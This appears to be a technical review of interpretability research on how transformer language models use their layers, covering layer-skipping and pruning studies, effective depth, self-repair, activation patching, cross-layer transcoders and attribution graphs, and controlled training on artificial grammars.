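Unless they say otherwise, Csordás and colleagues used only ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. For each pair of layers, they reported the largest effect at any position in any prompt, because some late layers may be needed only rarely. A single token can therefore produce a high value. A low value is stronger evidence because it means no token in the sample showed a large effect, but ten problems could easily fail to trigger a mechanism that the model seldom uses.

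To find direct connections, they subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input of one later layer, without letting the change spread further. Only some pairs of layers had strong links, and the layers in those pairs weren't always close together. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the tests on two Qwen 3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that later layers depend more on what intermediate layers write than on what the outermost layers write.

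*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that late layers also have a weak influence in protein models. Skipping much of the second half of a 15-billion-parameter model had little effect on subsequent layers. In models that don't generate their sequences from left to right, skipping some of the early layers also had little effect on the output. Not all language models show this pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently and store information in the stream, and the model began to combine information across positions only at around layer 40.

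### Stretching a computation over more layers

A deeper model might use its extra layers to do new kinds of computation or to do the same computation in smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each of the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B, for a total of 1,344 maps. If the larger model did something new in its extra layers, the maps should have predicted those layers poorly. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, and the researchers conclude that the larger model is mostly a stretched version of the smaller one.

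This evidence comes from a single pair of models. The maps' error is also measured relative to the length of the whole state, so it could miss a new feature that varies little but matters to later layers.

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models scored higher, even after controlling for width. If the extra layers only make smaller adjustments, those adjustments still seem to help.

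### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to reduce such profiles to one number. A model's effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to a computation. Hu and colleagues placed its end at one of three points:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between contributions and the stream changes from negative to positive
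- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3

They divided the result by the number of layers to compare models of different sizes. The table gives this ratio for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
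|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The ratio stays fairly stable as models grow, which agrees with the stretched computation that Csordás and colleagues describe. It depends much more on the definition than on model size. The 14B model has about 15 layers left over by the cosine measure, but only two by the overlap measure. The claim that language models waste much of their depth therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold.

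Hu and colleagues also compared these models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning and found no increase in effective depth. They suggest that reasoning models do better because they process more tokens, rather than computing more deeply at each one.

Hu and colleagues say that the measures are somewhat unstable. For a 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure gave a ratio of 0.75 on everyday language questions and 0.89 on competition maths, but 0.07 on GSM8K. The KL divergence on GSM8K probably dipped below the halfway mark early for some reason unrelated to effective depth, since a ratio of 0.07 would mean that the model's effective depth on school maths is only two layers.

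### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and a layer can only use what earlier layers have written. We might therefore expect harder problems to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later positions. The score is higher when the model relies more on its later layers. They calculated it for maths problems at several levels of difficulty and for factual questions that require different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. It stayed flat in both cases.

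Another test replaced a single token's state with an average state, which removes the information specific to that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, every part of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network, whether it belonged to an early step or a late one. If the model solved the steps in sequence, the parts used in later steps should have mattered until later layers.

Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from HellaSwag (everyday language), GSM8K (school maths) and AIME24 (competition maths), though their figures varied somewhat between datasets. In all three 14B models, the cosine ratio was 0.56 to 0.58 on HellaSwag and 0.65 to 0.69 on the two maths sets. It was no higher for competition maths than for school maths, so the difference may have more to do with the kind of text than with difficulty.

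In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for the opposite view. They gave models short family stories with two to ten relations, using 100 stories for each number of relations. In one two-relation story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The answer is always one token, so the model has to work it out without writing down any steps.

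They first used the logit lens to track the answer across layers. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it started to rise several layers earlier for the short stories.

They also traced how information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and ran the model on both versions. They then copied the state at a single layer and position from the original run into the altered one. If copying the state at the changed word restores the original answer, that word's information hasn't yet moved to later positions. If copying the state at the last position restores it, the information has arrived there. The layers in between move and combine the information.

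In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers when the story was longer. On average it also reached the last position earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations. Each comparison used about 30 stories.

The effect was clearer after finetuning on the task. For longer stories, the finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models started combining information earlier and finished later. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights, the models used much more of their depth to combine information and reached the answers to long stories at later layers. These models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers updated only the attention weights, in a restricted way, the models kept their general ability and could handle longer stories, but the logit lens showed little difference in depth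 between easy and hard stories.

An average like the depth score could miss this change. If a model relies equally on layers 10 to 14 for a short story and on layers 6 to 18 for a long one, it uses more than twice as many layers for the long story, but the average layer is 12 in both cases. Curth and colleagues also think the earlier studies averaged over too many tokens to detect the difference. Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, even when the problem is hard.

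The studies agree that pretrained models adapt their depth only slightly, if at all. Stories with more reasoning steps are also longer, so the differences that Curth and colleagues found might partly reflect length instead of the number of steps. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models did use more layers for later steps, at least in the four examples the researchers inspected. Finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data had only a marginal effect.

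### Losses that easy benchmarks miss

Pruning studies delete many layers and keep the smaller model if it still performs well. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) did this to models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, then finetuned them briefly on web text to repair the damage. Accuracy on question-answering tests fell abruptly once the pruning passed a certain point, while perplexity changed smoothly. According to Csordás and colleagues, removing half the layers in that study had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but harmed performance on maths.

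Results like these, which suggest that deep layers are dispensable, depend on how the model is tested. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B and scored MMLU in different ways. When they only compared the probabilities of the listed answers, deleting the earliest layers caused almost all the damage. When the model had to generate its answer, deleting middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially.

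Deleting certain single layers of Qwen 3 8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues infer that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers. But layer 35 is the last layer, and removing it may lower accuracy by preventing the model from writing coherent text, even if its reasoning is intact.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, addressed this problem by testing arithmetic without generation. They gave models prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large losses across 200 problems, so the deletions harmed more than the quality of the writing. In Qwen 2.5 7B, deleting layer 23 sharply increased the number of unbalanced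 brackets in generated code. Summaries remained good unless the deletion made the text as a whole degenerate.

Retraining after layers are removed restores some abilities more than others. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and finetuned the rest on answers from the intact model, it regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that require generation. Finetuning on GSM8K raised its accuracy there from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. The researchers don't rule out full recovery with more data and computation.

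Long chains of reasoning are even more sensitive to layer removal. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave pruned models reasoning budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens. Intact models improve as the budget grows. Qwen 3 8B largely kept this benefit with one layer removed but lost it with two or three removed, and a 7B model was badly impaired after losing just one. Finetuning on 10,000 worked solutions didn't restore the benefit. The pruned models often checked the same step repeatedly.

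Small errors can add up over a long answer. If every token carried an independent 0.1% risk of a mistake from which the model never recovered, a 1,000-token solution would avoid such mistakes only 37% of the time. The same error rate would hardly affect a one-token answer. Even with 95% top-1 agreement, at the upper end of what Lad and colleagues found, the altered model's first choice differs from the original's at one position in twenty.

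The effect of removing several layers isn't simply the sum of the effects of removing each one. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of from left to right. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy when the removal method avoided neighbouring layers, but only 40% when the method could remove consecutive layers. A model may keep working without one layer because a neighbouring layer does similar work, but fail when both are removed.

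### Compensation and unfamiliar inputs

Later components can also hide the effect of a deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer often made up for part of the loss. Some late MLPs normally lower the leading token's score, and they can also soften the effect of a deletion by lowering it less afterwards. The models had been trained without dropout, so this compensation didn't come from training with missing parts.

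*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to individual attention heads and to text from the whole pretraining distribution. It found self-repair in many later layers of different models, but the repair was incomplete and its amount varied between heads. Part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written. If deleting a head leaves these neurons with less to erase, the output changes by less than the head's lost contribution.

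*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that backup components respond to their inputs in the same way whether or not the network is damaged, rather than switching on in response to damage. The researchers studied how four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much other components supported the verdict.

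They express the strength of the signal as a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons carry no information about truth, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. Within this range, the support from a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. In the intact model the component contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. Without the core signal it contributes 1. Ablating the core signal would make the component look like a backup that had just switched on, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

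Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion doesn't apply to whole networks, because the components were chosen for having weights that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The tests also covered only single neurons, heads and similar directions, so the straight-line rule may not hold when an entire layer is removed.

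Their dose scale also shows that setting an activation to zero can distort a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 3, and zero is far outside the normal range. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which pushes the signal well past the one for "false", and a dose of 3 on the false statement, which strengthens the existing signal.

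Deleting a whole layer can give later layers unfamiliar inputs, which makes the layer seem more important than its own function warrants. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is why deleting the first layer does so much damage. They regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, because all the other layers were trained on its output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first layer's MLP also produces the massive activation that creates the attention sinks. Without that layer, heads throughout the network would lose the token where they normally put their unused attention, and predictions would suffer even if the layer did nothing to process the text's meaning.

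## Tracing one computation through the layers

Deleting a layer removes everything it does, for every feature and at every position. To find out how a model answers a particular question, researchers have to intervene on smaller parts, such as the state at a single position or a single latent. This can reveal which layers carry a piece of information on the way to the answer and, in the best cases, which features led to which others.

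### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". We run it on the Seattle prompt and save its states. Then we run it on the Paris prompt and overwrite the state at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the model now answers "Seattle", the copied state carried enough information to determine the answer.

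To measure partial effects, let $m$ be the score of "Seattle" minus the score of "Paris". The patch transfers this share of the difference between the prompts:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Paris prompt}}}{m_{\text{Seattle prompt}} - m_{\text{Paris prompt}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 on the Seattle prompt, −2 on the Paris prompt and 1 after the patch, the share is 3/6 = 0.5.

A state contains everything that earlier layers have written, so a successful patch at some layer doesn't mean that this layer produced the information. If we remove layer 1 from the imaginary three-layer network, copying in the state from an intact run restores C whether we copy it after layer 1 or after layer 2, even though layer 2 adds nothing. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by copying only what a layer adds. In this example, copying only layer 2's contribution would not restore C.

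### Causal tracing and the choice of layer to edit

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for where GPT models store facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "the Space Needle", so that the model usually stopped giving the right answer, and then restored the original activations in one place at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token often brought the right answer back. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts about the subject, and they developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one such MLP.

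Hase and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the layer with the largest tracing effect is the best one to edit. For many facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, and found almost no relation. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little effect. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did.

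For example, suppose we want C to end at 2 instead of 1 in the imaginary network. We could make layer 1 add 4 to B instead of 2. We could also leave layer 1 alone and make layer 2 add 2 to B, even though layer 2 had no part in the original computation. Either change works because layer 3 reads the total in B, no matter which layers added to it.

Hase and colleagues' finding therefore undermines the inference that a layer stores a fact if restoring its activation restores the answer. It also means that a successful edit isn't evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. The tracing results are still evidence about which activations carry the information during a run.

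### Joining word pieces into a name

Before a model can retrieve information about a subject, it often has to combine several tokens to represent that subject. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". Combining them is part of detokenization, the first stage Lad and colleagues describe.

In 2024 Kaplan and colleagues used patching to look for whole words that models had assembled from pieces. They copied the state at a split word's last piece into a prompt to repeat a word, and checked whether the model produced the whole word. They found that models combine the pieces mainly in the early and middle layers. This establishes that one state contains the whole word, but it doesn't explain how the model combined the pieces.

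For the mechanism, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model. In GPT-2, the input at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position embedding $p_i$. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore splits into six terms:

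$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ combines one head's query and key weights, $b$ comes from its query bias, and $\sigma$ is the normalisation at each position. The $e_i W e_j^\top$ term measures the affinity between two tokens. The $p_i W p_j^\top$ and $b\,p_j^\top$ terms involve no token embeddings, and together they favour nearby tokens.

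For the token "iens", head 7 had the strongest affinity with "sap" of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, followed by "Al". Joined to "iens", they form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head ranked "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's affinities predict which pairs of tokens are common in web text. The average AUROC was 0.88 for head 7 and 0.40 for head 1, whose affinities are highest between identical tokens. So head 7 tends to attend to a nearby token that often comes before the current one, which is what joining word pieces requires.

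Common pairs aren't always words, though, and attention scores only determine which tokens a head attends to. To form a word, the head also has to copy useful information from the earlier piece, and an MLP may have to turn the combination into a new feature. Kamoda and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

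In 2023 Geva and colleagues traced the rest of the process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They blocked attention between chosen positions over a band of layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

According to their account, the early layers first build a representation of the company at "Music", the subject's last token, and the MLPs in these layers enrich it with many of the company's attributes. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the last position. In later layers, attention heads extract the owner from the enriched representation and write it at the last position.

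The state at "Music" may therefore contain attributes that this prompt doesn't need, such as the company's line of business, and a probe could decode those too.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Patching and blocking attention can identify which layers and positions are important, but not which features interact there. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to trace links between individual latents. A sparse autoencoder isn't ideal for this because it describes the activations on either side of an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. A transcoder imitates the MLP, using a few active latents to predict the MLP's output from its input.

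In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^l$ is the stream at layer $l$, the latents there have activations

$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l),$$

and the predicted MLP output is a sum over all the latents that have read at or before layer $l$:

$$\hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

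Cross-layer transcoders shorten chains of repeated latents by letting each latent write to several layers. Suppose four layers in a row each strengthen the feature "Copenhagen". With a separate transcoder for each layer, a path through the network may include four nearly identical latents, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder needs only one latent, which reads at the first of these layers and writes to all four.

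Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced all seven steps to latents at layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

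### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how latents influence one another and the output on one prompt. To build one, researchers first run the model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run.

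The resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms make up any difference. The purpose is to make the links linear, so that each latent's input, before its activation threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

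where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well what $s$ writes matches what $t$ reads, either directly through the stream or by way of the frozen attention heads.

Suppose $s$ has an activation of 3 and, for each unit of activation, writes (0.4, 0) at layer 5 and (0.6, 0) at layer 6. If $t$ reads the direction (1, 0) at layer 8 and no attention is involved, $s$ contributes 3 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 3 to the input of $t$. If another latent contributes −1 and nothing else contributes, the input to $t$ is 2.

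Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers keep the parts with the most influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then label the latents and group similar ones by hand.

In an 18-layer model, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" contained two main paths to "basketball". One led from "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote sports in general. The other led from "Michael Jordan", which a latent had already detected at layer 1, to latents for basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group of latents greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other group less. The model therefore recalls this fact at least partly through parallel contributions that add up at the output.

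### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

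The graph contained two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with latents for saying a capital to promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" latents had direct positive links to "Austin" latents.

The researchers then intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents, hardly changed the "say a capital" latents, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" latents made the model answer with something other than a capital.

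They also swapped the intermediate step by inhibiting the "Texas" latents on the Dallas prompt and activating the "California" latents from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states could also change the answer, but some needed a stronger intervention. These experiments are good evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer. They don't rule out the direct route, because a strong enough swap could overpower it.

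Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the smaller Gemma 2 2B followed the same order on a similar prompt, activating "Texas" latents first and "say Austin" latents afterwards, again alongside shortcuts. In a public annotated graph for the Dallas prompt in this 26-layer model, one latent labelled "say Austin" is at layer 23. Those labelled "say a capital" are at layers 7, 16, 17 and 21, so latents with the same role can be spread over more than half of the network.

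Averages across several prompts also suggest a progression with depth. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that latents that kept their role when the researchers changed the entities were at layer 6.3 on average, and latents that promote a particular output were at layer 16.4. These are relative depths of about 0.24 and 0.63. A LessWrong post with the same title says the evidence is limited to short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B.

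Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku tend to begin with latents for tokens and end with latents for outputs, usually with more abstract latents in between. After pruning, earlier positions often have latents only in the early layers, while the last position has them throughout the network. This suggests that the model often gathers information from earlier tokens first, then does much of the remaining computation at the last position. This interpretation agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half of a network has little effect on later tokens.

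The short chain from Dallas to Austin leaves out much of the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes other latents that are active on a nearly identical prompt, including some that respond to "capital" in its financial sense and some that promote the word "governor". In Haiku, one latent in a late layer lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next token. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such latents regulate the model's confidence, like Lad and colleagues' suppression neurons.

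### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

One limit is that transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalised error of about 11.5%, while the one for Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and no error terms, its top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.

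The errors matter most on unusual text. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused the request, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal.

The graph also doesn't explain how attention patterns form, because it treats them as frozen. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War didn't show how Haiku selected 1945.

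In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. As in Liu and Deng's scores between latents, each pair of features contributes one term to a head's attention score, but this method includes only features active on the prompt. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair a feature for "Aunt" at the current position with a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

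### When a transcoder skips a step

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without using the same steps as the model. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and in the version used to build the graph. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over more layers, so long chains in the graph are less reliable than single links.

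The interventions are also not fully independent of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention during their perturbations and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues note that the way they apply the intervention guarantees some of the predicted effects on latents. They rely most on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin".

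In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) found that ablating the latents and paths their transcoder had identified in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 changed output probabilities much more than ablating random ones. This shows that the latents matter, but a graph could contain all the important latents and still connect them in the wrong order.

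A LessWrong post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates such a failure in a two-layer network whose steps are known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs, and the second combines them.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Instead, first-layer latents detected the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the second layer's output directly. The transcoder had replaced a chain of two steps with two parallel single steps, although the real network fails without the link between its layers.

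The post argues that the training penalty encourages this. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a latent's decoder vectors. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total length of 4. An early latent can therefore take over work from later ones with little increase in the penalty, whether the later layers repeat the same feature or compute a new one.

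Real language models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from latents at layers 0 and 1 of a published cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution was spread fairly evenly over all layers.

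Some of this concentration is unavoidable because the graph assigns everything a latent writes to the layer where the latent reads. The penalty may not be the main cause, since a reader who trained transcoders for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer reported little change in how active latents were distributed over depth. A latent's layer in such a graph is only the layer where the transcoder reads the feature, so the average depths of 6.3 and 16.4 in Gemma may be too early.

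Because transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps, finding "Texas" on one route from Dallas to Austin makes that step more credible. The direct route is less certain, because a transcoder would create this kind of link by skipping "Texas".

### Extra steps without extra depth

Csordás and colleagues' depth score stayed flat as questions required more steps, which seems to conflict with the chain through Texas. But an attribution graph describes one prompt, while the depth score averages over many. A model may use the chain on some prompts and shortcuts on others, or combine both on the same prompt. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of intermediate concepts worked on many two-step questions but not all, so such chains aren't limited to the Dallas prompt, though they may not occur on all two-step questions.

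A chain could also exist on every prompt without changing the depth score. The model may look up "Texas" in layers it would use anyway to process "Dallas", and a one-step question about the capital of Texas still needs the late layers to produce the answer. The score also counts only a layer's effects on later positions, so it can miss steps at the last position before the answer.

Other evidence suggests that depth can still limit a chain of steps. In 2024 Biran and colleagues studied two-step questions that models had answered wrongly. They copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. In up to 66% of cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Trying many choices makes success more likely, but the result suggests that models sometimes complete the first step too late to carry out the second.

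To distinguish these explanations, researchers could choose a large set of two-step questions before looking at any graphs. They would pair each with a one-step question of the same length, such as "the capital of the state called Texas is". They would then change the city and the model's representation of the state independently, without holding attention fixed.

| City in the prompt | Representation of the state | Answer if the model uses the chain | Answer if it uses a shortcut |
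|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | Austin | Austin |
| Dallas | changed to California | Sacramento | Austin |
| Oakland | held at Texas | Austin | Sacramento |

Lindsey and colleagues' swap corresponds to the second row. The third row would be a useful addition because it tests whether the city still affects the answer when the state can't change. The researchers would have to hold every representation of the state fixed. Any they missed could carry "California" to the answer and look like a shortcut from the city to the answer.

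Researchers could then group the questions by how closely the answer follows the state, and measure how skipping each layer affects the answer. If only the questions that rely on the chain used more layers than their one-step partners, the flat average would come from mixing them with questions that rely on shortcuts. If neither group used more layers, the model would fit the chain within the depth it already uses for a single step.

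## Theory and controlled training on why roles differ with depth

All the layers of a transformer have the same form, and before training they differ only in their random weights. If they end up with different roles, the cause must be the task, the architecture or the training. These causes are hard to separate in a trained language model, so researchers train small transformers on artificial data with a known structure, or change how the layers are connected.

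There are at least four possible causes, and more than one could be at work.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The first layer receives tokens and the last has to predict one | token-like features at both ends |
| Later steps need the results of earlier ones | a fixed order of steps, and failure in networks with too few layers |
| The residual stream grows, so each addition changes it less | late layers that gradually weaken, and a different profile under a different normalisation |
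| Training favours many small refinements | extra layers that share the same computation instead of adding steps |

### Parsing a sentence of unknown shape

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained GPT-2-style transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below, and the symbols on the lowest level are the tokens. The transformer receives every token except the last, which it has to predict. To do this well, it must infer which hidden symbols produced the tokens, although the training data never includes them.

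The inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction. Suppose a small grammar has these rules for producing tokens:

- P produces "a b"
- Q produces "c d e"
- R produces "d f"
- T produces "a b c"

A sentence can be P followed by Q, but never T followed by R. The first four tokens are "a b c d" and the fifth is missing.

The inside pass works upwards from the tokens. For every stretch of tokens, it calculates how likely each symbol is to produce that stretch. Here it finds two ways to divide the sentence. If the symbols are P and Q, the last token is "e", and if they are T and R, it is "f". The outside pass then works downwards and weights each symbol by how well it fits the rest of the sentence. Since T can't be followed by R, the weight of "f" is 0 and the answer is "e". In general, if $O(z)$ is the weight that reaches token $z$ at the missing position,

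$$P(x_d = z \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}) = \frac{O(z)}{\sum_{z'} O(z')}.$$

If the grammar allowed both combinations but used P and Q twice as often, "e" would have a probability of 2/3 and "f" 1/3. If we knew in advance that the sentence divides after the second token, the inside pass would never have included T and R.

Parley's grammar had three levels of rules and eight symbols on each level. In the test sentences every symbol produced three others, so each sentence had 27 tokens. Some transformers trained only on sentences of this shape. Others trained on a mixture of 1,872 shapes, in which the test shape appeared about once in 8,000 sentences.

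With a fixed shape, three layers were enough, and each layer added one level of the grammar. Once the network had learned $k$ levels of rules, a linear probe after layer $k$ could already make the best prediction those levels allow. With varying shapes, a three-layer network never reached the best possible prediction, even when Parley made it wider and trained it for about 10 million steps. Six layers were enough, and a 12-layer network had nearly the same training curve. We would expect this if later steps depend on earlier ones. But the three-layer network's failure doesn't prove that three layers can't do the task, since training may have missed a solution that exists. Parley conjectures that the minimum is four layers.

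Parley then looked for three hidden symbols by probing the networks trained on varying shapes. Two of the symbols produced three tokens each, and the third produced the first nine tokens of the sentence. Each probe read the state at the last token its symbol produced. These probes reached their final accuracy by the middle of the network, at layer 3 of 6 or layer 6 of 12. A probe for the missing token, at the last position, kept improving through the second half. Parley concludes that the first half performs the inside pass and the second half performs the outside pass. The probes show that the hidden symbols are present by the middle, but Parley didn't intervene to test whether the second half uses them.

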